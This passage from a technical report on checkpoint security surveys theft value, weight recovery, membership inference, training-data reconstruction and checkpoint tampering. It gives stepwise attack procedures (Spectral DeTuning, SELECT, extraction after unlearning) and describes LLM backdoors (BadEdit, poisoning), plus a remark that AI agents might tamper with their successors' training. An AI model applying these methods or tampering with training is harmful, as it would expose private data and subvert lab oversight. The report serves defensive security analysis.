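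NVIDIA tested checkpoint averaging throughout a run of 25 trillion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), while the learning rate was constant, the best average beat the latest single checkpoint by 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks. The advantage mostly disappeared as the rate fell over the last 5 trillion tokens. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that training at a constant rate and averaging checkpoints could match a model trained with a falling rate.

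Averaging checkpoints adds less to a model whose learning rate has already fallen. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested many combinations of late checkpoints and found small gains in German, but did not treat averaging as a decisive source of the model's ability.

A series of checkpoints from the constant phase is therefore worth more than any one of them. Averaging them takes only addition and division, which an ordinary server with enough storage can do.

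In some projects, the finished model is an average of checkpoints. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, spaced 25 steps apart. Anyone who has those six checkpoints and the weighting can compute the base model.

### What a base checkpoint lacks

A stolen base model has not been through post-training, which can contribute much of a current model's performance on agent tasks. The largest K2-Horizon model passed 37.8% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, after mid-training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 46.1%, and further fine-tuning raised it to 70.2%. Almost half of the final score thus came from post-training. Qin and colleagues compared two other models before and after post-training on SWE-bench Verified:

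| Model | Base, one attempt | Base, solved at least once in eight attempts | Post-trained, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34% | 56% | 49% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 38% | 59% | 74% |

The comparison is loose because the base models worked in a different format and received the first three steps of each task from another model's attempt. Even so, the middle column suggests that base models can solve many tasks that they usually fail. Post-training makes them more reliable. For example, after a failed test, the post-trained models were about twice as likely as the base models to make a valid new edit.

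The K2 team found similar changes. Its base model often got stuck sending interrupt commands to a slow terminal. Fine-tuning on example sessions taught the model to wait and to use the format that the test software required, and rejected replies fell from 1.49 to 0.11 per attempt. A thief with good examples could also teach a stolen model such habits.

The computing cost would be modest. K2-Horizon's last round of fine-tuning used 330 billion tokens, about 2% as many as pretraining, and would cost roughly $75,000 at the prices above. Reinforcement learning is harder to run, but the K2 team published its code for that too. A thief could generate training examples with any good open model. The resulting model would probably be worse than the lab's own assistant if the lab's advantage comes from its post-training methods.

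Fine-tuning can also make up for some missing mid-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that applied identical fine-tuning to a base model before and after 500 billion tokens of mid-training. The mid-trained version scored 3.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 1.0 higher on Terminal-Bench. These gaps are far smaller than the jump from 10% to 27% that Qin and colleagues saw without fine-tuning. The results don't conflict, because the models differ and the fine-tuned one had already trained on long documents. But scores from raw checkpoints probably exaggerate how much a thief would be missing after fine-tuning the stolen model.

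### Checkpoints that may matter more than the released model

A lab often builds a family of products on one base model. The K2 team, for example, trained five separate specialists from a single mid-training checkpoint. Someone who steals the base model can do the same, and can choose different specialities.

A late base checkpoint may also be usable immediately, because some base models can now follow instructions as well as continue text. K2-Horizon's mid-training data included instructions and conversations, and its largest base model averaged 92.1 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Four rival models scored between 91.4 and 94.3 after post-training.

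Specialist and teacher models can be stronger than the product they help to create. When the K2 team merged its specialists, the merged model kept most of each specialist's gains, which implies that it lost some. The difference can be much greater when the teacher is larger than the student. In 2025 Meta announced that it had used Behemoth, a very large unreleased model, to teach its smaller Llama 4 models. A lab that protects weights according to whether it deploys them could protect its most capable model less well than its products.

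Labs also train versions without refusals, so they can measure how much a model could help someone planning an attack. A thief who steals one of these versions doesn't have to remove the refusals. The usual argument against giving these versions extra protection is that anyone with stolen weights can easily remove the refusals anyway.

The reply is largely right about refusals. Fine-tuning the largest K2-Horizon model on 100 million tokens, a generous amount for this purpose, would take $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, or 11 GPU-hours costing $22. The model's 758 gigabytes fit on one server with eight H200 GPUs if the thief uses LoRA. Even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the job would cost a few hundred dollars. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove the guardrails of open models. Stealing a version without refusals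 would save a competent thief perhaps a few days of work, though it may matter more to someone who could not do that work.

The reply is much weaker for knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner. Running 300 million tokens through the K2-Horizon model would cost a thief less than $100, but the thief would also have to find the right text, and the model might still not learn it well.

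Filtering the data before pretraining keeps dangerous knowledge out of every checkpoint, but if a lab removes the knowledge after pretraining, all the checkpoints from before the removal still contain it. Better removal methods make those earlier checkpoints more valuable to a thief, because the knowledge becomes harder to restore in the released model.

### Recovering the weights from before fine-tuning

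A thief may not need to find the earlier checkpoint at all. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, presented Spectral DeTuning, a method for calculating a model's original weights from several fine-tuned versions of it. It applies to versions made with LoRA. For any one table of weights, version $i$ is

$$W_i = W + M_i$$

where $W$ is the original table, which all versions share, and $M_i$ is the change that fine-tuning made. LoRA limits each $M_i$ to a low rank $r$, which means that it combines only $r$ simple patterns.

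Two versions are not enough. Subtracting one from the other removes $W$ and leaves $M_1 - M_2$, which could split into two low-rank changes in many ways. More versions rule out the wrong splits, because a single $W$ has to leave a low-rank remainder in all of them. The attacker searches for it as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a guess for $W$, such as the average of all the versions.
2. The attacker subtracts the guess from each version and keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns in the remainder as an estimate of $M_i$.
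3. The attacker subtracts each estimate from its version and averages the results, which gives a better guess for $W$.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

Horwitz and colleagues aimed to recover a model's exact original weights using only a few fine-tuned versions of it. They demonstrated the method on a personalised version of the image generator Stable Diffusion and on a Mistral language model fine-tuned to align with human preferences. Earlier attacks had tried to restore the original model's abilities rather than its exact weights.

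The method would rarely work on a frontier lab's main models. It relies on low-rank changes, and labs often update all the weights in post-training. The attacker also needs the weights of several versions with the same starting point, and customers who use a lab's models over the internet don't get those weights. Even then, the method recovers only the shared starting point. If a lab first trains an assistant to refuse and then makes a LoRA version for each customer, an attacker who has those versions recovers the assistant with its refusals intact.

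The attack is more relevant to companies that give customers fine-tuned weights to run themselves. Inside a lab, the greater danger is that a thief who has the assistant's weights and the stored difference between the assistant and the base model can use a simpler calculation, subtracting the difference from the assistant's weights to get the base model.

### How fast a checkpoint loses value

A leak in January 2024 shows that an old model can still be valuable. Miqu-1-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, appeared on the forum 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight in fewer bits, and it carried a watermark, which did not stop the leak.

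Mistral had built the model on Meta's openly available Llama 2. The Decoder reported that the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest published model at the time, in most of the community's first tests. The leaked file was a complete older model, not a checkpoint from an unfinished run, but a checkpoint left with a customer or contractor could leak in the same way. Stolen or leaked weights can therefore rival publicly available models even if they don't come from a lab's newest model.

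A stolen model gives the thief extra ability only until an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, matches it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Other measurements give longer lags. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and Semafor cites a similar range from the UK government's AI institute. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on tests whose questions are private. Developers cannot train on those questions, so these tests are probably the fairer measure.

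| What the measurement covers | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK institute, cited by Semafor |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

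The lag starts from a model's release, but intermediate checkpoints exist before that. Suppose a thief takes a checkpoint three months before the lab releases the model and needs two months to finish the training. If open-weight models catch up four months after the release, the thief has an advantage for

$$3 + 4 - 2 = 5 \text{ months}$$

With the lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, the advantage lasts seven to eight months. The final weights of a model released a year ago have no advantage left by any measure in the table, so a checkpoint from 80% of the way through the next model's pretraining is worth more to a thief. Labs should therefore protect checkpoints most strictly during the training run and in the months around the release.

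These estimates are averages, and they compare models that developers have released. If a lab keeps its strongest model for internal use, open-weight models may take much longer to match it. The lag could also grow if the companies that publish their weights lose access to chips or stop publishing. A lab would therefore do better to check the current lag, especially for dangerous skills, than to set a fixed checkpoint age at which it relaxes protection. It also has to consider any private text the model may have memorised, which remains sensitive even when a better public model exists.

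## What checkpoints reveal about the training data

A thief can also learn about a model's training data from its checkpoints, and two checkpoints of the same model are much more useful for this than one. If the later checkpoint predicts a document much better than the earlier one, the lab probably trained on that document in between. The overall change in the weights gives clues about the rest of the data. These methods work best on small fine-tuning jobs and can rarely pick out a single document from a large pretraining set.

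### Comparing losses under two checkpoints

Membership inference relies on the fact that training on an example lowers the model's loss on it. The simplest attack guesses that an example was in the training data if its loss is low. This often fails because some text, such as a standard contract clause, is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it.

An earlier checkpoint shows how hard the example was to predict beforehand. If $\ell(\theta; z)$ is the loss on example $z$ of a model with weights $\theta$, the attacker computes the difference or the ratio

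$$\Delta(z) = \ell(\theta_{\text{before}}; z) - \ell(\theta_{\text{after}}; z), \qquad R(z) = \frac{\ell(\theta_{\text{before}}; z)}{\ell(\theta_{\text{after}}; z)}$$

and guesses that the lab used the example in that interval if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a hospital letter has a loss of 2.90 per token under the earlier checkpoint and 2.50 under the later one, while a contract clause goes from 1.20 to 1.15. An attacker with only the later checkpoint would pick the clause as the more likely training text because its loss is lower. With both checkpoints, the attacker can see that the letter's loss fell by 0.40 and the clause's by only 0.05. Training also lowers the loss on similar text, so the attacker needs to compare the letter with hospital letters that the lab did not use. If their loss fell by about 0.05, a drop of 0.40 is strong evidence that the lab trained on the letter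 between the two checkpoints.

Researchers rate such attacks in two ways. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The true-positive rate is the share of training examples that the attack correctly identifies at a fixed rate of false alarms, often 1% or 0.1%. The true-positive rate is a better measure of whether an attacker can be sure about one person's record.

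### How the attack developed on small models

*Updates-Leak* (Salem, Bhattacharya et al., 2019) studied an attacker who can query a model before and after an update but cannot see its weights. The attacker sends the same 100 inputs to both versions and uses a separately trained network to interpret the differences in their outputs. When the update used a single image from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack identified the image's class with 96% accuracy. When the update used 100 images, the attack identified their most common class only 29% of the time, about three times the rate of guessing.

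*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests the difference and the ratio of an example's scores from two versions of a model. It uses an average to explain why seeing both versions helps. If a clinic publishes a mean age of 50 for 1,000 patients, then 50.1 after ten more join, anyone can subtract the total age of 50,000 from the new total of 50,601 and find that the ten new patients have a mean age of 60.1. It is much easier to tell whether a particular person is among those ten than among all 1,010.

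The same effect appeared in trained models, which are more complicated than an average. In one test, a model was updated on ten pictures of clothing. The attack using both versions of the model was right 79% of the time, compared with 52% for the best attack using only the updated version. With 320 images, the accuracy of the attack using both versions fell to 70%.

Neither the difference nor the ratio was always better. Jagielski and colleagues showed why by analyzing one training step on one example. With some loss functions, the step multiplies the example's loss by a fixed factor, which the ratio reveals, while with others it subtracts a fixed amount, which the difference reveals. They also proved that, under realistic assumptions, the earlier version doesn't help an attacker who learns only whether each answer was right or wrong.

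A series of checkpoints can also show when an example entered the training data. The timing can itself be sensitive, for example if it shows when a patient became ill.

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026), in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out which checkpoints in a series reveal whether an example was in the training data. For simple averages, they proved that all the useful information is in the pair immediately before and after the example was added. An attacker with that pair does equally well however much data is added later, while the signal in the final average fades. For models trained by gradient descent, their attack compares the change in the weights with the gradient that the example would have produced.

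The researchers tested the attack on a small image classifier trained for 2,500 steps with differential privacy, saving up to ten snapshots. The attack on the weights detected planted examples better than attacks that used only losses or only the final model. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew which interval to check, and the planted image was the most unusual of 1,000 candidates. An attacker who doesn't know the interval can look for the largest change across the whole series, though this is somewhat less accurate. The mathematical result doesn't cover optimizers that use past gradients, such as Adam.

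An early checkpoint can also provide a better baseline for testing whether an example was in the training data. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) compares the example's score with the scores of similar examples from outside the training data. If the model has memorised the example, the most similar of these also get unusually good scores, which makes the difference harder to detect. Scoring the similar examples with a checkpoint saved before much memorisation has happened reduces this problem.

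Rita and colleagues trained 64 image classifiers and added 500 test images to the training data, using each image to train half of the models. On CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their best attack identified 85% of the added images. An earlier attack that also needed no extra models identified 23%, and one that trained many comparison models identified 97%. In one test on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using an early checkpoint raised the share identified from 75% to 99%.

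A thief should expect lower rates than these. The team gave the hidden images wrong labels to increase memorisation, and chose whichever early checkpoint leaked the most. A thief could not identify that checkpoint without already knowing some of the answers.

If a model was fine-tuned from a public one, an attacker can download the base model as the earlier checkpoint and needs to steal only the fine-tuned weights. This makes a fine-tuned model riskier than most other checkpoints if stolen. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called EZ-MIA, which runs a text once through each model and compares the probabilities they give the correct token at positions where the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. If the text was in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model usually gives the correct token a higher probability than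 the base model does, even at those positions.

### Single documents in a large training set

Some early successes at identifying language models' training data came from flawed tests. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training examples and articles from after 2023 as examples outside the training data. A simple classifier with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the training examples at a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the older and newer articles differed in content and style.

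*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to build a fairer test. Developers shuffle their data before pretraining, so the text used before a checkpoint is of the same kind as the text used after it. The team took a late checkpoint from each of several Pythia models and tested whether six published attacks could tell text used before it from text used after it. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of the attacks did significantly better than guessing. The paper cites a stronger attack by another team that succeeded on pretraining data but requires training many comparison models.

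Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much an attack gains from comparing two checkpoints, which those six attacks did not do. They repeated the official mid-training of the OLMo 2 model with about a billion weights, using the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, except for 7,814 documents they swapped in. They chose each document by coin flip from a pair of similar type, length and difficulty, and held back the other. The original run was public, so they could compare two models whose training data differed only in the swapped text.

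The results below are for 4,832 documents that were new to the model and were each used once in training. The last column shows how many matched pairs an attacker needs for an 80% chance of showing that a whole collection was in the training data.

| What the attacker compares the trained model with | AUC | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.519 | – |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 87 |
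| A run on the original data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The original run, identical except for the swapped text | 0.767 | 13 |

A thief with two checkpoints from one run would get an AUC of about 0.6 from this method. Its higher scores require another training run on nearly the same data, and a thief who already has that data doesn't need membership inference.

Even the best comparison identified only 3.8% of the training documents at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 8.8% with a refined statistic. If 0.2% of the documents a thief checks were in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 documents the basic test flags would be false alarms.

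Some kinds of text are easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for short forum posts, they detected 52% of them. Repetition also made documents much easier to detect. The attack detected 6% of scientific papers that the model trained on once, 41% of those repeated four times and 79% of those repeated eight times. These shares are rough because each repeated group contained only about 100 pairs. Removing duplicates from training data therefore also makes individual documents harder to detect.

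The comparison with similar documents that the lab did not use was essential. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers, and training on it also made papers that were in neither run easier to predict. This general improvement was almost twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. When the team compared 13 unused papers with unused forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. To show that a lab used a certain publisher's archive, a thief would therefore need to find very similar material that the lab left out.

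### Why early checkpoints can expose more

Banaei and colleagues also scored every document at 24 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart. For documents used in the first 4,000 steps, each token was on average about 9% more probable at the next checkpoint than it would otherwise have been. By the end of mid-training, which lasted nearly 24,000 steps, only 21% of that effect remained. Across all documents, 68% of the effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The true decline is larger, because the first measurement came on average about 500 steps after the model trained on the document.

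This forgetting isn't apparent in the finished model, where early and late documents were about equally visible. The model trained on late documents when the learning rate was close to zero, so they affected it less, but it also had less time to forget them, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

If a document appears early in the run, a checkpoint saved soon after the model trains on it thus carries a signal about five times as strong as the final model does. How much this improves detection is harder to predict, because the study gives detection rates only for the end of mid-training and later stages. A thief comparing two checkpoints from one run would also have to separate the document's effect from the model's general progress. Even so, an archived checkpoint can contain much stronger evidence about private text than the released model does.

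After the official post-training, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

### What a weight difference reveals

Membership inference can confirm a guess that a text was in the training data, but only if the thief already has the text. A thief who has no candidate documents can instead use the weight difference between the two checkpoints to build a substitute training set. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that does this by picking public documents whose combined effect on the base model would be similar to that of the secret data.

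For a single document $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = -\nabla \ell(x; \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base weights and $\theta_f$ is the fine-tuned weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a high score means that a step on this document would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects a large pool of public text. If the fine-tuned model is a classifier, the attacker uses it to label the pool.
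2. The attacker creates artificial checkpoints by blending the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions.
3. The attacker computes each document's gradient at these checkpoints, for the last layer only, and compresses it to a few thousand numbers.
4. The attacker picks documents one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the sum of all the gradients so far closest to the right direction.
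5. The attacker trains the base model on the chosen documents.

Picking the documents with the highest individual scores works badly because those documents tend to be alike. Suppose the weight difference points along $(1, 1)$, two documents would each move the weights by $(3, 1)$, and a third would move them by $(1, 2.5)$. The two similar documents have the highest scores, but together they move the weights by $(6, 2)$, which is about 27 degrees away from the weight difference. Combining one of them with the third document gives $(4, 3.5)$, which is about 4 degrees away.

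Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on GPT-2 classifiers fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. For AG News, a task that sorts news stories into four topics, SELECT chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000. A model trained on those passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for one trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. The gap between SELECT's passages and the real data was wider for film reviews, where models trained on them reached 64% and 81% respectively.

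They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on web pages from MS MARCO, a collection of search material. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 3.3 with random documents, 2.3 with documents chosen by SELECT and 2.0 with the real data. Part of this improvement doesn't depend on the weight difference, because choosing the documents that were easiest to predict gave 2.8. With a smaller Llama model, that simple method did almost as well as SELECT, at 2.63 compared with 2.61.

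The documents SELECT chose produced a model similar to the original, but they did not closely resemble the original training data. In the MS MARCO test, they shared no more vocabulary with the real data than random documents did. SELECT came closer to the real data when the pool contained some of it, so an attacker may be able to use SELECT to find leaked documents. For text that exists only inside a hospital or a lab, SELECT can at best find a substitute.

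A thief may also want to know how much of each kind of data a lab used. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from the same two sets of weights. It takes a few hundred or more examples from each possible source and measures how strongly the examples' gradients point towards the fine-tuned model at 15 blended checkpoints. A small network, trained on models whose data mix is known, converts these measurements into a percentage for each source.

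The best version of the method estimated each source's share of the training data with an average error of 4.6 percentage points on BERT and 10.4 on GPT-2. Assuming equal shares would have given an average error of 15.4 points. The sources were categories in four labelled datasets, such as news topics, and each model had trained on only 5,000 examples, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a frontier lab's data.

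Real checkpoints from the fine-tuning runs gave worse estimates than the blended ones, with average errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points. Huang and colleagues think this is because real training follows a noisy path. A thief with the weights from before and after fine-tuning may therefore learn little more about the data proportions from the checkpoints in between. A thief with a full resumable checkpoint may not need to estimate the proportions, since the data loader's saved settings can include them.

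Fine-tuning also leaves traces in a model's predictions on unrelated text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs ordinary web text through the base and fine-tuned models, lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and counts which tokens appear on the lists most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour the word "cake" even where the text has nothing to do with food.

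Kocher and colleagues designed their method for auditors, but a rival could use it to find out what a lab was trying to teach a model between two checkpoints. One of their test models had learned false facts about both cakes and computer code, and the method separated the two topics. It also found a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial documents used for training. On models with planted biases, it found words related to more than a third of the biases without any targeted search.

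| Method | What the thief needs | What the thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| Loss comparison | Two checkpoints, the exact text to check and similar unused text | Whether the lab probably trained on that text |
| SELECT | Base and fine-tuned weights, a large pool of text | A substitute training set |
| WARP | Base and fine-tuned weights, examples from each possible source | A rough share for each source |
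| Diff Mining | Token scores from both models, ordinary text | Words that hint at the topic or aim |

None of these methods recovers training text that the thief has not already seen. The best evidence that a pair of checkpoints can help do this comes from research on unlearning.

### Checkpoints from before and after unlearning

Unlearning means removing the influence of certain examples from a trained model, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their data. Exact unlearning retrains the model without those examples. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, which takes less compute but can damage the model.

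Exact unlearning protects the removed text in the new model, but it also gives an attacker a clean comparison with the old one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that generates text with both models and exaggerates the difference between them. In simplified form, the score for each possible next token $t$ is

$$s(t) = \log p_{\text{after}}(t) + w\,\big(\log p_{\text{before}}(t) - \log p_{\text{after}}(t)\big)$$

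With $w = 1$, this is the old model. With $w = 2$, the attack favours tokens that became less likely after the removal.

Suppose the removed text said that a writer was born in Lisbon. The old model gives Paris a probability of 40% and Lisbon 30%, and the new model gives Paris 40% and Lisbon 3%. The old model alone would output Paris. With $w = 2$, the score corresponds to the square of the old probability divided by the new one, which is 0.4 for Paris and 3 for Lisbon, so the attack outputs Lisbon.

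The experiment used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. On ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap on a 100-point scale, the retrained model's output scored 44 against the removed answers. That model had never trained on them, so 44 is a baseline for good guessing. The old model's output scored 57, and output produced using both models scored 64. The share of answers counted as successfully extracted rose from 7% with the old model alone to 12% with both.

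With five approximate methods, adding the new model raised the score by only 0.3 to 2.1 points. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* attributes this partly to the damage these methods do to the model, which makes the comparison less useful.

Much of the leak came from the old checkpoint, so a lab that retrains a model but keeps the old version in an archive has not really removed the data. Publishing the new model then makes the archived copy more revealing, because the two can be compared. If the old weights were public, the lab can't prevent this comparison, because anyone who downloaded them can make it.

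### Differential privacy when checkpoints are visible

Differential privacy limits membership inference however good the attack is. If training satisfies the definition with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, then for any attack

$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \delta$$

If we ignore the tiny $\delta$, an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate can identify at most 2.7% of training examples when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and about 20% when it is 3. When $\varepsilon$ is 8, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false-alarm rate.

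The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD, which adds noise to clipped gradients, depends on what the attacker can see. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) distinguishes full-state access, where the attacker has the weights from throughout training, from hidden-state access, where the attacker has only the final weights. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step, because researchers do not know how to prove a general guarantee without that assumption.

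If a lab calculated $\varepsilon$ in the standard way, the privacy guarantee still holds after a thief has copied every checkpoint. The guarantee also covers Adam's running averages, because the optimizer computes them from gradients that already contain the noise.

A model's developer usually publishes only the final weights, so researchers have asked whether hiding the rest gives people in the data more protection than the proof promises. They test this with audits, in which they plant examples, attack the model and work backwards from the results. An attack that catches a share $p$ of the planted examples at a false-alarm rate $q$ shows that

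$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{p - \delta}{q}$$

If it catches 20% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true $\varepsilon$ is at least about 3. Real audits also allow for chance.

Many audits of final models found less leakage than the proof allows, which suggested that hiding the checkpoints helps. But *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function for which hiding them doesn't help at all. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) found that hiding the checkpoints also gave no extra privacy when the attacker inserted a specially designed gradient at every step. When the attacker inserted these gradients less often, the leak reached the theoretical limit only with large batches and a loss function chosen to help the attacker. Hiding checkpoints may therefore protect people in ordinary training runs, but a lab can't rely on it as a general guarantee.

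Audit results also depend on the attack, and a low one can simply mean that the attack was weak. On CIFAR-10 models trained with DP-SGD, Rita and colleagues measured an $\varepsilon$ of at least 1.3 with an earlier method, 1.8 with their early-checkpoint attack and 3.0 with many comparison models. DP-SGD still cut the share of images that the early-checkpoint attack caught from 85% to 2.5%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

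If a lab reports a smaller $\varepsilon$ by assuming that nobody sees the intermediate checkpoints, the figure becomes invalid if someone steals them. The guarantee for one run also does not extend to others. Engineers often test a fine-tuning job without the added noise before they start the private run. If a checkpoint from such a test on the same records stays in storage, a thief can attack it instead.

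## Tampering with stored checkpoints

Someone who can change a checkpoint may do more harm than someone who can only copy it. After a failure, a training run restarts from its latest checkpoint, so an altered file affects everything the model learns afterwards. Llama 3's run failed about every three hours, so if an attacker had altered its newest checkpoint, the run would soon have loaded it.

In security engineering, integrity means protection against unauthorised changes. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems used by the US government, argues that integrity gets less attention than secrecy. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. One form of subversion is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a secret trigger.

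Some researchers worry more about poisoned training data than about direct changes to weights, which they consider easier to detect. They make an exception for swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the lab's file with it. They also think AI agents may one day tamper with the training of their successors. An agent that manages training jobs could well have the write access to do this.

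### Files that run code when loaded

Python's pickle format saves an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs, so whoever writes a pickle file can run commands on any machine that opens it. PyTorch's standard save function uses pickle. When a large run restarts, hundreds of machines may load the checkpoint, so an attacker who can write to the checkpoint folder can potentially read everything those machines can access, including weights and training data.

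PyTorch has a loading option, `weights_only=True`, that is supposed to accept only plain data. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that a malicious file could run code despite this option in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the developers fixed it in version 2.6.0. According to the advisory in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou discovered the flaw, and PyTorch's documentation had described the option as safe.

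The safetensors format, from the AI company Hugging Face, avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to carry out. A file starts with a short header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of each table, and the rest is numbers.

Safetensors is made for tables of numbers, but a resumable checkpoint also contains settings, counters and the data loader's position. Many training frameworks still save these with pickle. A lab may therefore release its final weights in a safe format while restarting its own runs from an unsafe one. Safetensors also doesn't stop an attacker from changing the numbers.

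### Altered weights

Banerjee and Aarne point out that crude changes are easy to spot. If an attacker sets many weights to zero, the zeros are visible in the file. Adding random noise to the weights raises the loss well above the value the lab logged when it saved the checkpoint.

Careful tampering can leave a model's loss almost unchanged. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BadEdit, which writes a backdoor directly into a model's weights using about 15 examples. The attack had a high success rate on models of up to 13 billion weights, barely affected their normal performance, and survived later fine-tuning.

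It is less clear whether a backdoor would survive the rest of pretraining. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that five batches of poisoned data planted a backdoor in a checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, and that it faded only slowly as the model continued training on clean text. But the checkpoint came from step 142,000 of a 143,000-step run, when the learning rate was at its lowest. A backdoor planted halfway through a run would have to survive far more training, at a higher learning rate.

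Comparing the altered weights with an earlier copy can expose a backdoor. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a model with 270 million weights, sometimes adding a backdoor that made its code send web requests to a different host. A script listed the tokens that the weight difference affected most. A language model then read the list and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

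At those rates, a lab that screened 1,000 models, including one with a backdoor, would get about 22 false alarms and have an 85% chance of catching the backdoored model. Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short rule-based script reading the same list. The method would probably work less well between two pretraining checkpoints, because ordinary training changes so much at once.

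### Altered optimizer values

No published study appears to have deliberately tampered with a stored optimizer state, but Adam's formula shows what could happen. Adam divides each update by the square root of $v$, its running average of squared gradients. Suppose an attacker sets $v$ to zero late in a run and leaves the rest of the checkpoint alone. After the next gradient $g$, the divisor is

$$\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2} = \sqrt{0.001}\,|g| \approx 0.032\,|g|$$

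if $\beta_2$ is 0.999. It would normally be about $|g|$, so the weights move about 32 times as far as they should. At a $\beta_2$ of 0.95, they move 4.5 times as far. Gradient clipping, the usual protection against sudden jumps, does not help because it limits the gradient before Adam divides by $\sqrt{v}$. Such an attack would probably cause a visible loss spike, so it suits sabotage better than subversion.

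Even small errors in the averages change the next update. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, compressed the averages of a small language model to 8 bits with a standard method. For 2,469 of a million weights, the next update changed by more than 1% of the learning rate, and the largest change was 12.9%.

These errors may not matter for long. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a model with 31 million weights resumed training with averages that no longer matched its weights. After 2,500 more steps, its perplexity was 23.96, compared with 23.90 for an untouched run, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

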